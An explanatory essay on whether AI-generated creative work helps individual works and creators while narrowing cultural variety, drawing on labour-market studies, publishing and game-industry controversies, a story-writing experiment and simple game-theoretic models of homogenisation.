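# Long-Run Cultural Effects of AI-Generated Creative Work Compared with Effects on Individual Projects and Creators

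## Single works, their makers and the culture they add up to

Generative media are texts, images, music or video that an AI model produces from a prompt (a typed instruction) or another input, such as a sketch. Companies train these models on very large collections of existing works, most of which people made and put on the web. In training, a model picks up statistical patterns in the collection, such as which words tend to follow which, how light falls on water and where a chorus usually comes in. Someone who types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" gets a new picture that fits those patterns. Most public arguments about generative media concern one work or one person, such as an illustrator who lost a commission or a game studio whose players objected to its use of machine-made art. Fewer consider what happens to a culture as a whole when millions of people use generative media for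 years.

The question arises because producing one more work now costs so little. Training a model is expensive, but a finished model can make another picture for a few cents. Google's 2026 prices for developers are about three to seven cents for a standard image and about ten cents for a second of video. At that rate, the footage for a ninety-minute film costs $540, though a careful filmmaker would discard many takes and pay for more. OpenAI charges for text by the token, a fragment of a word, and its standard prices for a million tokens of output run from $0.50 to $50, depending on the model. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so its text costs between about seven cents and $6.50, excluding any tokens the model spends on planning. When a picture took an illustrator a day, the price of that day limited how many pictures were made. That limit has mostly gone, and the remaining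 limit is the time a person spends deciding what to ask for and looking at the results.

### A dispute about blog pictures

In April 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, debated whether the movement should avoid AI art outside research. An AI-generated cartoon at the end of a forum announcement prompted the debate, though the person who started it readily conceded that the cartoon threatened nobody. But the creator of the poker video game Balatro had recently disowned AI art and removed a volunteer moderator who had allowed it on the game's message board. If the people around a small game could refuse AI art on ethical grounds, perhaps a movement concerned with ethics should at least discuss it.

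Defenders of the pictures argued that no artist loses a fee, because hardly anyone commissions an illustration for a forum post and, without a generator, the post would carry a free stock image or no image. In a more serious use, one commenter's wife, preparing a conflict mediation in Uganda, made twenty photorealistic images of land disputes and violence for the training sessions. She could never have paid someone to make them, and nearly all the participants thought the people in them were real. The environmental objection also looked weak for any one user. One commenter estimated that generating 10,000 images in a year would add about 0.3 per cent to an average American household's electricity use.

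The critics had little answer to this arithmetic for a single picture, but their better arguments did not depend on it. They said that AI companies had trained their generators on artists' work without consent or payment, that each casual use helps to make this look normal, and that tolerating it now sets a precedent for worse later. One commenter argued that a human rival is one person with limited hours, while a company can run as many copies of a model as it likes and could put a great many artists out of work.

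The defenders and the critics can both be right, because the defenders were mostly considering the effects of one choice and the critics those of a habit. This picture may have cost nobody a fee, and artists might still be worse off if everybody illustrated everything this way.

In *Should we avoid using AI images in activism*, a 2026 thread on the same forum, an activist described posting AI-made comics about a heatwave and about animal farming. Once readers learned that AI had made the comics, they stopped discussing the climate and criticised the method, citing electricity, water, copyright, errors, bad taste and general fatigue with AI. The activist decided to work mostly from personal photographs and free stock images. A cartoonist in the thread complained instead about the "limited range" of AI cartoons and claimed to recognise them in a millisecond. The claim about recognition may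 be wrong, since people often guessed no better than chance in the activist's own informal tests. The complaint about range concerns AI cartoons as a group, so studying one comic could not confirm or refute it.

### Three places to look for an effect

A work-level effect is a change in the quality, cost or reception of a single creative work or project. A creator-level effect is a change in the income, skill or opportunities of a person who makes creative work. A culture-level effect is a change in all the works that a society makes and pays attention to, including how varied those works are and how fast new things appear among them.

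AI-generated work can benefit individual works and their makers while making the wider culture less varied. Suppose a thousand authors each self-publish a fantasy novel, and none can afford an illustrator. Last year they made their covers from clip art, and the results were bad but varied. This year each author asks an image generator for ten covers and keeps the best. Every cover improves, and the authors benefit because their books look professional. Illustrators lose no income, since these authors couldn't have hired them anyway. But if the generator tends to answer requests for epic fantasy with a cloaked figure gazing at a distant castle, this year's covers will look better than last year's and much more alike. Each author made a reasonable choice and couldn't have noticed the loss of variety by looking at one cover.

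Photography, by contrast, hurt many creators but, on most accounts, benefited the culture. *Art and the science of generative AI* (Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes how portrait photography largely replaced portrait painting, to the detriment of people who painted portraits for a living. But photography also freed painters from having to record how things look, and Impressionism and modern art followed.

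People who argue about generative media often shift between claims about individual works, their makers and the wider culture. The Prindle Institute quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, granted that image generation must be "a little bit of a bummer" for artists but called wider access to creative tools "a big net win for society". "Society" here means the people who previously lacked the time or money to make things and now can. This is a real gain for many individual creators, but it does not show whether their works, taken together, are more varied than what came before.

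The levels also affect each other, sometimes after a long delay. In *A note on the threat to art from AI*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) argues that AI could harm major artists by taking work from minor ones. He begins with Karl Marx's contrast between John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature to, and the "literary proletarian of Leipzig", who turned out books to order. Bertram was at first comforted by the thought that AI threatens only the second kind of writer. He changed his mind because major artists mostly come out of a milieu that includes teachers, critics, dealers, suppliers and many people who trained as artists and never quite made it. If those people can no longer earn a living from decorative or merely entertaining work, art schools lose their students and future major artists have nowhere to learn. On this account, a loss that begins with commercial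 illustrators becomes a loss to the culture a generation later.

Some of his readers expected the opposite. One, who draws webcomics as a hobby, pointed out that thousands of people already make art with no prospect of being paid. Another thought that an artist might soon make a feature film alone, shot by shot, as a novelist writes a book.

### The claim about the sum

The claim is that many creative choices, each harmless or even helpful by itself, may over the years have a combined effect that matters more than any one of them. It is easy to confuse with the older and louder argument about whether a machine can make art.

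The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had revived that argument in the *New Yorker*. He argued that art results from making a lot of choices. By his count, a ten-thousand-word story contains about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains far fewer. The model must fill in the rest, either with a kind of average of what other people have chosen or by imitating a particular style. Some people replied furiously, comparing the article to old complaints about electric guitars and phone cameras.

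The political scientist Henry Farrell noticed that many of these critics also found the output of current models ugly or boring, so in *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* (2024) he set aside the question of what counts as art. He argues that even if people can make art with these tools, wide commercial use of them could still make culture duller, because a culture needs a supply of things that nobody could have predicted, and the tools tend to produce predictable work.

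Farrell explains why predictability matters by borrowing from the musician Brian Eno, who has himself done a lot to develop automatic composition. In an early essay, Eno compared experimental music to an organism that cannot know how its environment will change. It survives by producing variety, within limits, and reinforcing the variations that prove useful, some of which begin as mistakes. Farrell extends the comparison to culture in general. People learn an art by doing it badly, correcting most of their errors and building on the few that lead somewhere interesting. A tool that lifts everyone straight to moderate competence may take away both kinds of error. Farrell thinks the errors that current models do make tend to be repetitive and lead to nothing new.

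This does not contradict the defenders in the forum debate. The blog picture may have cost no artist a fee, and the trainers in Uganda were better off. The claim is about the combined effect of many people's choices, which no individual user sees, since each maker gets the whole benefit of a quick, decent picture and bears almost none of any loss of variety. People who accept the claim could still disagree about how such a loss would compare in size with a lost livelihood. The claim could also be wrong, because if different people use the tools to go in different directions, the same millions of small choices would add up to a gain in variety.

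### Wider or narrower

Epstein, Hertzmann and their co-authors described both outcomes early, in the journal *Science* in June 2023. They saw generative AI as a new medium, comparable to photography or digital music, and thought that predictions of the end of art were as mistaken as earlier ones. Musicians had seen digital sampling as the end of music, but it helped produce hip hop and drum'n'bass. They did not predict how wide a range of art the new medium would yield.

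AI could widen the range of creative work because it lets people who never learned to draw or play an instrument make pictures and songs. This larger and more varied group of makers may bring in subjects and tastes that professionals had neglected.

Culture could narrow because a model, unlike a camera, draws on the earlier work in its training data. In a longer version of the article, Epstein and colleagues note that web data over-represents some parts of the world, and that a model may learn to imitate what is common in its data at the expense of what is rare. Its output can then be more biased than the data. If developers train later models on that output, the result is what Epstein and colleagues call an "aesthetic flywheel", in which a style perpetuates itself. Recommendation systems on social media may also narrow culture, since they reward whatever holds attention and creators imitate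 whatever gets rewarded.

Both mechanisms could operate at once. Ten times as many people might make pictures while the pictures become more alike, and reasoning alone cannot show which effect is larger. The article measures neither effect, and its authors ask other researchers to find ways to do so. Two of the fourteen authors worked for Adobe, which sells generative tools, and three had helped OpenAI test its models before the article came out. The article discloses these connections.

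Writers are still divided along these lines. Time's *How AI will make art worse* (2026) is more hopeful than its title suggests. It argues that new technology has repeatedly shifted attention from how a work looks to why someone made it, and that AI will therefore push artists to be less polished and more human. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) warns of cultural stagnation, arguing that generative systems left to run on their own drift towards whatever is most familiar.

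Testing either view requires more precise terms than "dull" and "fresh". Homogenisation is an increase in the similarity among works by different people, beyond whatever sameness already existed. Plenty of work was already similar, and one of Bertram's commenters remarked that the culture industry had been turning out generic work for a century before AI. Collective diversity is how much the works in a collection differ from one another, which is separate from how original each one is. If ten people each publish a story about a lighthouse keeper receiving letters from the future, a reader who comes across only one may find it strikingly original, but the ten stories together have very low collective diversity. A routine western, a routine romance and a routine ghost story are more diverse as a collection, even though none of them is original.

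Two further terms describe what people contribute when a model produces the work. Curation is human selection among finished or candidate works, as when an editor picks stories for a magazine, a designer keeps one logo out of forty, or the author keeps the best of ten castles. Artistic direction means human decisions about what a work should be, made before and during production. For example, an author might decide that the cover must show the villain's kitchen, drawn like a page from an old seed catalogue, and keep revising until it does. According to Fortune, people who stay involved in making things with AI often choose among generated options where they would once have started from scratch, which is curation with very little direction.

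An artist's direction is harder to locate in generative work than in a painting, where the brushwork shows traces of what the painter wanted. Epstein and colleagues suggest looking for it in the choice of training data, the wording of prompts and what the artist does with the output. They adapt the standard of "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons. A generative system meets this standard when the result reflects the maker's intention and the maker can learn to anticipate what the system will do, so that it is fair to hold the maker responsible for the output. Current tools may fall short in a way that affects variety, since some artists report struggling to get a model to produce an unfamiliar style at all.

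## What changes for single projects and creators

Creators who use generative media usually save time and money, and the savings go beyond pictures and text. Game studios, for instance, pay a producer to work out what the team must build, in what order and with which skills. A first plan takes one or two weeks of the producer's time and costs $2,400 to $4,800. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) covers fourteen months of records from an AI tool that writes such plans for independent developers. The plans took 5.1 minutes on average and cost between 27 and 58 cents each. Madanamootoo co-founded the company that runs the tool, and the study didn't compare the quality of the tool's plans with that of a producer's. Madanamootoo and Alla also warn that a cheap plan doesn't make a game easy to build, since somebody still has to do the work.

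Some of the resulting work would not otherwise exist, like the training images for the mediators in Uganda, but it is hard to say how much. The number of games released each year on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, rose from 9,654 in 2020 to more than 20,000 in 2025. Madanamootoo and Alla decline to attribute that growth to AI. Free game engines and Steam's $100 listing fee had opened the market to almost anyone before generative AI arrived.

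### What discovery can cost

The savings come with the risk that the audience will find out AI was used. In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, picked it up, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. By then, readers on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube had been complaining about the prose for months. According to *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall, 2026), they pointed to an adjective before almost every noun, constant similes and descriptions in lists of three.

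In March 2026 the New York Times gave Hachette evidence of AI use in the horror novel *Shy Girl*. Hachette cancelled the American edition a day later, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and withdrew the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 copies. The book appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use. The founder of Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, ran a test suggesting that AI had generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. The novelist, Ballard, denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who worked on the self-published version had done so without her knowledge. Hachette requires its authors to disclose any use of AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

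Nobody has publicly settled how the book was written. Wall points out that the cancellation looks like a verdict of guilt but may only reflect doubt, including doubt about copyright, because American law protects only work with a human author. An author can therefore have a book cancelled on suspicion alone. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked in Publishers Weekly (2026) how writers who haven't used AI are supposed to prove it. One novelist facing a similar accusation has offered drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a writer who lost a contract of that size after detection tools raised suspicions about an unpublished manuscript.

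A games studio fared even worse. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Postal game developer shuts down after its project was cancelled*, players who watched the first trailer for *Postal: Bullet Paradise* decided that some of its artwork was AI-generated. The publisher, Running With Scissors, insulted these players, and the developer, Goonswarm Games, posted working files to show that people had drawn everything. Within days the publisher said its trust in the developer was "broken" and cancelled the game, and Goonswarm announced that it was closing. The next day the studio conceded that the promotional art did appear to include AI-generated material, and said that outside artists had supplied it. The artists who had worked on the game itself, many of whom had nothing to do with the promotional art, lost the project and received threats.

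Other studios have been found using generative AI and come through with little harm. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won two prizes at the Indie Game Awards in December 2025, including game of the year, and lost both two days later because the rules exclude any game made with generative AI. It kept the many awards it won elsewhere. The AI-generated material was a set of posters on a pillar, which the studio had replaced shortly after the game's release in April, according to The A.V. Club.

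The penalty appears to extend beyond the famous cases. Steam requires developers to disclose generative AI in the content they ship. Ross Burton of the firm Game Oracle compared games with and without this label among 9,879 released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% carried it, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The raw figures for the two groups were fairly similar, but when Burton compared games with similar publishers, developer experience and genre, the labelled ones had about 53% fewer reviews. Review counts are a common stand-in for sales. The gap was widest for accomplished developers, and the label made no difference for low-quality games.

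Burton calculates that a hidden cause could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. Those are large effects, but a small budget might have both, because a team short of money is more likely to generate its art with AI and less likely to pay for advertising.

People who buy the labelled games seem reasonably satisfied with them. Madanamootoo and Alla found a median of 85.9% positive reviews for a sample of these games, about the norm for Steam. That fits with Burton's result if the label mainly keeps buyers away. AI is a frequent complaint in negative reviews of labelled games, according to Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic's *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026). *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that developers get no credit for disclosing generated sound when players can see undisclosed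 generated pictures. Developers therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and if no one notices, their sales figures are counted in the comparison group.

### Artists' earnings

To find out whether AI has reduced artists' earnings, a researcher has to estimate what they would have earned without it. Economists often do this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how earnings changed in a group that a new technology strongly affected and in a similar group that it barely affected. If earnings in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the technology.

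Makridis (2025) applied this design to the United States in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026), using the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event. He ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or assist with. His Gallup article, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives some of the scores, including about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for special-effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. He then followed the more and less exposed occupations from 2017 to 2024, using employers' payroll figures and a large Census Bureau survey that also covers freelancers.

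Earnings in the exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. In the payroll data, the estimate is slightly positive but not statistically significant. In the census data, exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, and some of that gain faded in 2024. The employment results were less consistent, with weaker growth in exposed occupations in 2023 under some versions of the analysis. The rise in working hours was clearer. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more drafts and coordination without earning more for it. If so, their hourly pay may have slipped while their annual earnings held steady.

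These results are evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay up to 2024, but they would not reveal a smaller loss or one confined to a few trades. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis calls the standard errors high and says the data cover only the early days. The exposure scores concern language models, whereas illustrators compete mainly with image generators. Average earnings also leave out anyone who has quit, so the average for illustrators goes up when a badly paid one takes an office job. The rise in hours began in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, so something else probably started it.

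### An accidental experiment in China

In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, a company that had just begun selling an anime image generator, and put the model online for anyone to use for free. Few people in China had been able to use such tools before, but the model and instructions for running it spread quickly on Chinese social media. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treated the leak as a natural experiment, meaning an unplanned event that creates something like a test group and a control group. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a leading Chinese site for commissioning art. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which the leaked model was unlikely to make well.

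Orders for the portraits rose sharply and their average price fell. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report need correcting, because they estimated changes in the logarithm of each quantity and read the coefficients as percentages, which is approximately right only for small changes. For a coefficient *b*, the proportional change is *e^b* − 1.

| Posted orders for anime portraits, relative to wallpapers | Coefficient | Change as reported | Change after conversion |
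|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Number of orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Total revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The reported figures are inconsistent, because a 64% fall in prices and a 121% rise in orders would have cut revenue by a fifth. After conversion they are consistent, and buyers were posting more than three times as many orders at about half the average price. For orders that artists completed, the same conversion gives a 39% drop in price, and revenue almost doubles.

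Most of the growth came from people who wanted a picture for personal use. Their orders grew roughly nineteenfold, and the average price of those orders fell by 63%. Commercial orders, which give the buyer wider rights, rose by about half, and their price fell by only 9%. Much of the lower average price may therefore reflect new customers with small budgets, and it doesn't show that artists cut their fees for existing clients.

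Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97% of the orders that followed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers still needed a person to revise a picture in response to comments, which image models did badly in 2022. Current models can revise a picture on request, so this need protects artists less now.

The study compares only two kinds of picture, which is its weak point, so a promotion for character portraits that autumn, or a change in how the site classified orders, would look just like an effect of AI. It reports standard errors of practically zero, but these result from having only two categories and don't show how precise the estimates are.

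Freelancers on Upwork, a large international site for short-term jobs, did worse. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) used the same kind of study design and found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT. The release of image generators had similar effects. The results may differ because the two sites serve different customers. A company that needs product descriptions has little use for more of them when the price falls, but a lower price may allow someone who has wanted a portrait of their game character for years to buy one.

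Some artists have responded to generative AI by holding work back. In November 2022 DeviantArt, a site where artists show their work, introduced an image generator and by default made members' pictures available as training data. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared digital artists who did not use AI with makers of physical crafts on the same site. After the change, the digital artists published 21% fewer works than the comparison with craftspeople would predict. Lin notes that other artists may learn less as a result, because they learn partly from seeing others' work.

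### What creators say

Surveys suggest more harm than the wage data do. In 2025, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% had already lost income to generative AI and 85% expected to earn less in future. Respondents thought genre fiction writers were the most vulnerable. Madanamootoo and Alla cite the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 professionals, in which 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Yet 36% used AI tools in their own work, and only 6% of those affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as a reason.

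A 2026 study from the Communication University of China collected nearly 1,900 valid responses from across the culture industries, including online fiction, music, games and short video. According to Beijing Daily's *最新报告：近九成创作者使用生成式人工智能，同质化成为普遍担忧* (2026), 89% of creators used generative AI, and 88.8% worried that content was becoming more alike and that poor AI work was crowding out human work. At least three-quarters of creators therefore both used generative AI and had these worries.

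Answers like these are good evidence of what people do and fear, but weaker evidence of cause. A novelist who loses a copywriting client may not know whether the client switched to a chatbot or ran out of money. People who are angry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and the losses that respondents expect may not happen.

But surveys can include losses that don't appear in the wage data. Some of the British novelists' lost income came from other jobs that had supported their fiction. If a novelist loses side work writing marketing copy, a table of authors' earnings may show no change, even though the novelist has less money to support the next novel.

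The studies suggest that the effects depend heavily on the type of work. Language models pose little threat to performers, while freelancers who sell routine text or images to businesses have already lost some work. Artists with an established presence on Mihuashi benefited in the first few months. Experience doesn't always help, though. On Steam, developers with a good record risk the most from an AI label, while beginners with no audience risk little by using generated art because they haven't yet built a reputation.

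### Where the next generation learns

Routine work also trains people. A young illustrator who draws pet portraits and cheap book covers earns a little money while getting better at drawing. If a generator takes those jobs, fewer beginners can afford to carry on, and some years later there may be too few experts, even for work that AI still does badly. Bertram's worry about the art schools is a version of this argument. Another version is more about practice than money. Madanamootoo and Alla observe that anyone can now produce a production plan without training, but the judgement needed to evaluate one is still scarce. People have usually developed that judgement by making plans themselves, including bad ones.

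The novelists' survey supports the claim that minor jobs pay for more ambitious work, at least in British fiction. The evidence on whether AI is taking those jobs is mixed. The losses on Upwork suggest that it is. On Mihuashi, however, the small, cheap orders that a beginner might hope for multiplied. Newcomers won under 3% of completed orders there after the leak, but they'd had less than five months to find customers. Zhang and colleagues don't say how newcomers usually fare in their first months, so the figure cannot show that AI shut them out. Makridis compares occupations, not age groups, so his averages could easily hide a bad few years for beginners.

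Suspicion of AI might also hurt beginners. The author Lincoln Michel, quoted in The Week on the *Shy Girl* affair, predicts that publishers will cope with a flood of machine-written manuscripts by relying more on connections with established writers. That would be bad for emerging authors, including those who have never used AI.

None of this research follows a group of beginners long enough to see whether they become skilled. It hardly could yet, because image generators and chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and a novelist or illustrator may need ten to mature. People may also find other ways to learn, as hobbyists who draw webcomics without pay already do. A useful test would be to count how many people enter each creative trade and how many are still in it five years later. The training argument is plausible, but so far the evidence covers only its early steps.

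### Orders, wages and reviews

The market data contain almost nothing about the works themselves. Zhang and colleagues counted orders and added up prices. The extra anime portraits might be varied, since each customer brought their own character, or they might nearly all have the same face, but the revenue would be identical. Makridis's data would also look the same whether composers had spent their longer hours on new kinds of music or on many versions of one jingle.

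Madanamootoo and Alla come closest to asking about this. They list several things people mean when they say AI is democratising games. One is a wider range of games, which they mark as not demonstrated. Their records contain clusters of similar plans, which suggest that the range may even be narrowing. They call AI's effect on the range of games the decisive open question.

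## How individual gains can add up to a shared loss

The range of games, stories, or songs could narrow even if everyone who uses AI benefits. Overfishing is similar, in that each boat profits from a bigger catch while the stock shrinks for all of them. A little algebra shows the conditions under which the same reasoning applies to culture.

Suppose *N* people share a culture, and each of them makes things and enjoys what the others make. Someone who uses AI on a work gains *b*, perhaps in saved hours or a better result. The work also turns out a bit more like everyone else's, which lowers the value of the culture's variety by *d* for each of the *N* people, including the maker. Makers who think only of themselves use AI whenever *b* > *d*. But the group loses *Nd* in variety each time, so it is worse off whenever *b* < *Nd*. If *b* lies between *d* and *Nd*, using AI benefits each maker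 individually but harms the group.

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 0.02 and *N* = 100. Each person deciding whether to use AI sees a gain of 0.98. If all 100 people use it, each gains 1 but bears 100 losses of 0.02, ending at −1. A person who refuses while the other 99 use AI does even worse, ending at −1.98, because the other works still become alike and the refuser goes without the benefit. Economists call a harm that falls on other people an externality, and a situation like this one a social dilemma.

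Most people read, watch and listen far more than they make. If only ten of the hundred are makers and all ten use AI, each maker ends up 0.8 ahead and has no reason to regret using it. The other ninety people lose 0.2 each, so the group has a net loss of 10.

These numbers are only an illustration. The conclusion follows if AI helps creators but makes their works more alike, if people are worse off for that sameness, and if most of the harm falls on people other than the creator who caused it.

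### An experiment with eight-sentence stories

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, published in *Science Advances*. They recruited 293 people in Britain through the paid-research website Prolific and asked each to write a story of exactly eight sentences for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer a topic (an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet) and one of three conditions. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and a third could request up to five. Writers could not paste the ideas into their stories. Of those with access to AI, 88% requested at least one idea.

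Then 600 other people each read six stories and rated them on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had been able to use AI. Doshi and Hauser averaged the ratings into a novelty score (how novel, original and rare the story seemed) and a usefulness score (how well the story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book).

| Compared with writers who had no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
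|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group (points on a 100-point scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also found the stories from the AI groups more enjoyable and more likely to have a twist, though no funnier. The less creative writers gained most. Before starting, everyone had taken a rough test of creativity by listing ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. That brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

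To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used an OpenAI model to turn each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compared each story's embedding with the average for the rest of its group. Such scores have their own problems, but by this measure the stories in both AI groups were more alike than the unaided stories. They were also closer to the AI's ideas, which is probably why they were more alike.

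The increase of 0.87 is small, roughly 1% of the unaided stories' average score of about 90. It is also 10.7% of the range of scores among those stories, a figure that Wan and Kalman (2025) misquote in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* as a 10.7% rise in similarity.

Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma. If writers find that AI-inspired stories get better ratings, they will use AI more, and published fiction as a whole may become less varied. The experiment supports the early steps of this argument, but it doesn't measure *d*, the value that a reader loses when stories become more alike. Each reader saw only six stories, picked at random from the whole collection, so the experiment didn't test whether people tire of reading many AI-assisted stories. The private gain may also be less obvious to writers than to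 readers. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than writers without it did, so they would have to learn of the benefit from readers or sales.

The formula leaves out the enjoyment readers get from a better story. If each of the *N* people gains *g* from the improvement, the group loses only when *b* + *Ng* < *Nd*. In the example above, a *g* of 0.01 would be enough to cancel the loss. With a large audience, the maker's gain hardly matters, and the outcome depends mainly on whether each reader gains more from better stories than they lose from more similar ones.

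The experiment used very short stories by amateurs, and Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for originality. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested ten models, including frontier ones, and found that the models' stories were still more alike than people's.

A more specific worry is that every AI idea on a given topic came from the same fixed prompt, which could itself have made the stories more alike. When Wan and Kalman reran the experiment with ideas from ten varied AI characters, the stories were no more alike than those written without AI, though with only 97 stories they could easily have missed a small effect. The value of *d* also depends on how people use AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that a collection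 of metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but the ideas stayed about as varied when AI helped writers explain their own metaphors. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when all users share the same AI agent, however, variety falls as more people adopt it.

The gain *b* might also shrink as use spreads, but this might not stop the process in time. In the mathematical model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026), AI output gets worse as more people use AI, because developers train later models on that output. People keep switching to AI until it no longer benefits them more than doing the work themselves, and by then the work they share with one another has become worse. With the values that Baumann and colleagues use to illustrate strong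 deterioration, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. This loss applies to work that people would do anyway, while the model predicts a gain for chores that nobody would do without AI.

### Why variety might be worth having

All of this assumes that people lose something when works become more alike. They may, because later makers build on earlier work. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who each try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original, and the next generation copies those. If AI does most of the work, the average copy improves but the results vary less, so the best copies beat the original by a smaller margin. Groups that relied on AI for most of the work were ahead at first, but groups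 that used it mainly for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations. Zhong and colleagues chose how much AI raised the average and reduced the variation, so the 18 generations are not a forecast.

Variety also serves people with different tastes. If nine in ten readers like a castle on the cover of a fantasy novel and the tenth prefers another scene, ten castle covers suit most readers but leave the rest without a cover they like. Then *d* is zero for most people and large for a few, and an average would hide that difference.

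Works also carry traces of the communities they come from. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026) describes research in which language models polished essays, news articles and Reddit posts. Afterwards it was harder to predict an author's age, gender, personality or politics from the text. Sourati and colleagues argue that the models pull writing towards the norms of well-off, highly educated Western men. If a community's way of speaking disappears from print, its members may feel the loss keenly even if readers elsewhere never notice.

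Some people value variety for its own sake, just as many people are glad that a language survives even though they will never learn it. Others find this puzzling, and counting sales or inventions could not settle the disagreement.

Sourati and colleagues' main argument is about how groups think. They begin with John Stuart Mill's view that people come to understand a subject by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". They then cite Hong and Page's finding that a group whose members approach a problem in different ways can outperform a group of the most able individuals, who may all get stuck at a point where someone with another method could carry on. They also cite research that traces breakthroughs to combinations of ideas from distant fields. Finally, they discuss the wisdom of crowds. When many people estimate a quantity, their errors partly cancel out, but language models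 tend to give nearly the same answer each time, so their errors cancel out much less.

This opinion article draws on other people's studies, and its arguments suit some kinds of creative work better than others. People in a varied group can correct one another's errors when they estimate a quantity, which has a true value, or solve an engineering problem, which has solutions everyone can recognise as better or worse. A novel has no such standard, so error correction can't be what makes a varied group of novelists valuable. The argument about combining distant ideas applies to novels much better, since writers borrow from whatever they have read.

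Sourati and colleagues accept that too much variety can make communication and coordination harder, and that a standard form of language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect. So *d* could be negative in some cases, meaning that a little more similarity would leave people better off.

### When being different pays

Creators in a crowded market have a selfish reason to care about variety. Ten similar novels compete for the same readers, so a novelist who writes something different may sell more copies. The writers of the similar novels therefore bear part of the shared loss themselves. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues on these grounds that the sameness seen in experiments is unlikely to last in competitive markets.

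In Raghavan's simplest example, two makers use the same AI tool and can produce two kinds of work. The popular kind is worth 3 to a maker who has it alone, the other kind is worth 2, and makers who choose the same kind split its value. If both make the popular kind, each gets 1.5, and either could do better by switching, but if both switched, each would get only 1. When both follow the same strategy, the stable outcome is for each to choose the popular kind with the probability *p* that makes the two kinds worth the same on average. The popular kind is worth 3(1 − *p*/2) on average, because the other maker also chooses it with probability *p* and so halves its value. The other kind is worth 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2) by the same reasoning. These are equal when *p* = 0.8.

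| What both makers do | Chance that each makes the popular kind | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore each other | 100% | 3.0 |
| Compete for the best return | 80% | 3.6 |
| Follow the shared rule that is best for everyone | 60% | 3.8 |

Competition achieves three quarters of the improvement that the best shared rule would bring. It falls short because a maker who picks the popular kind takes income from the other maker and ignores that loss.

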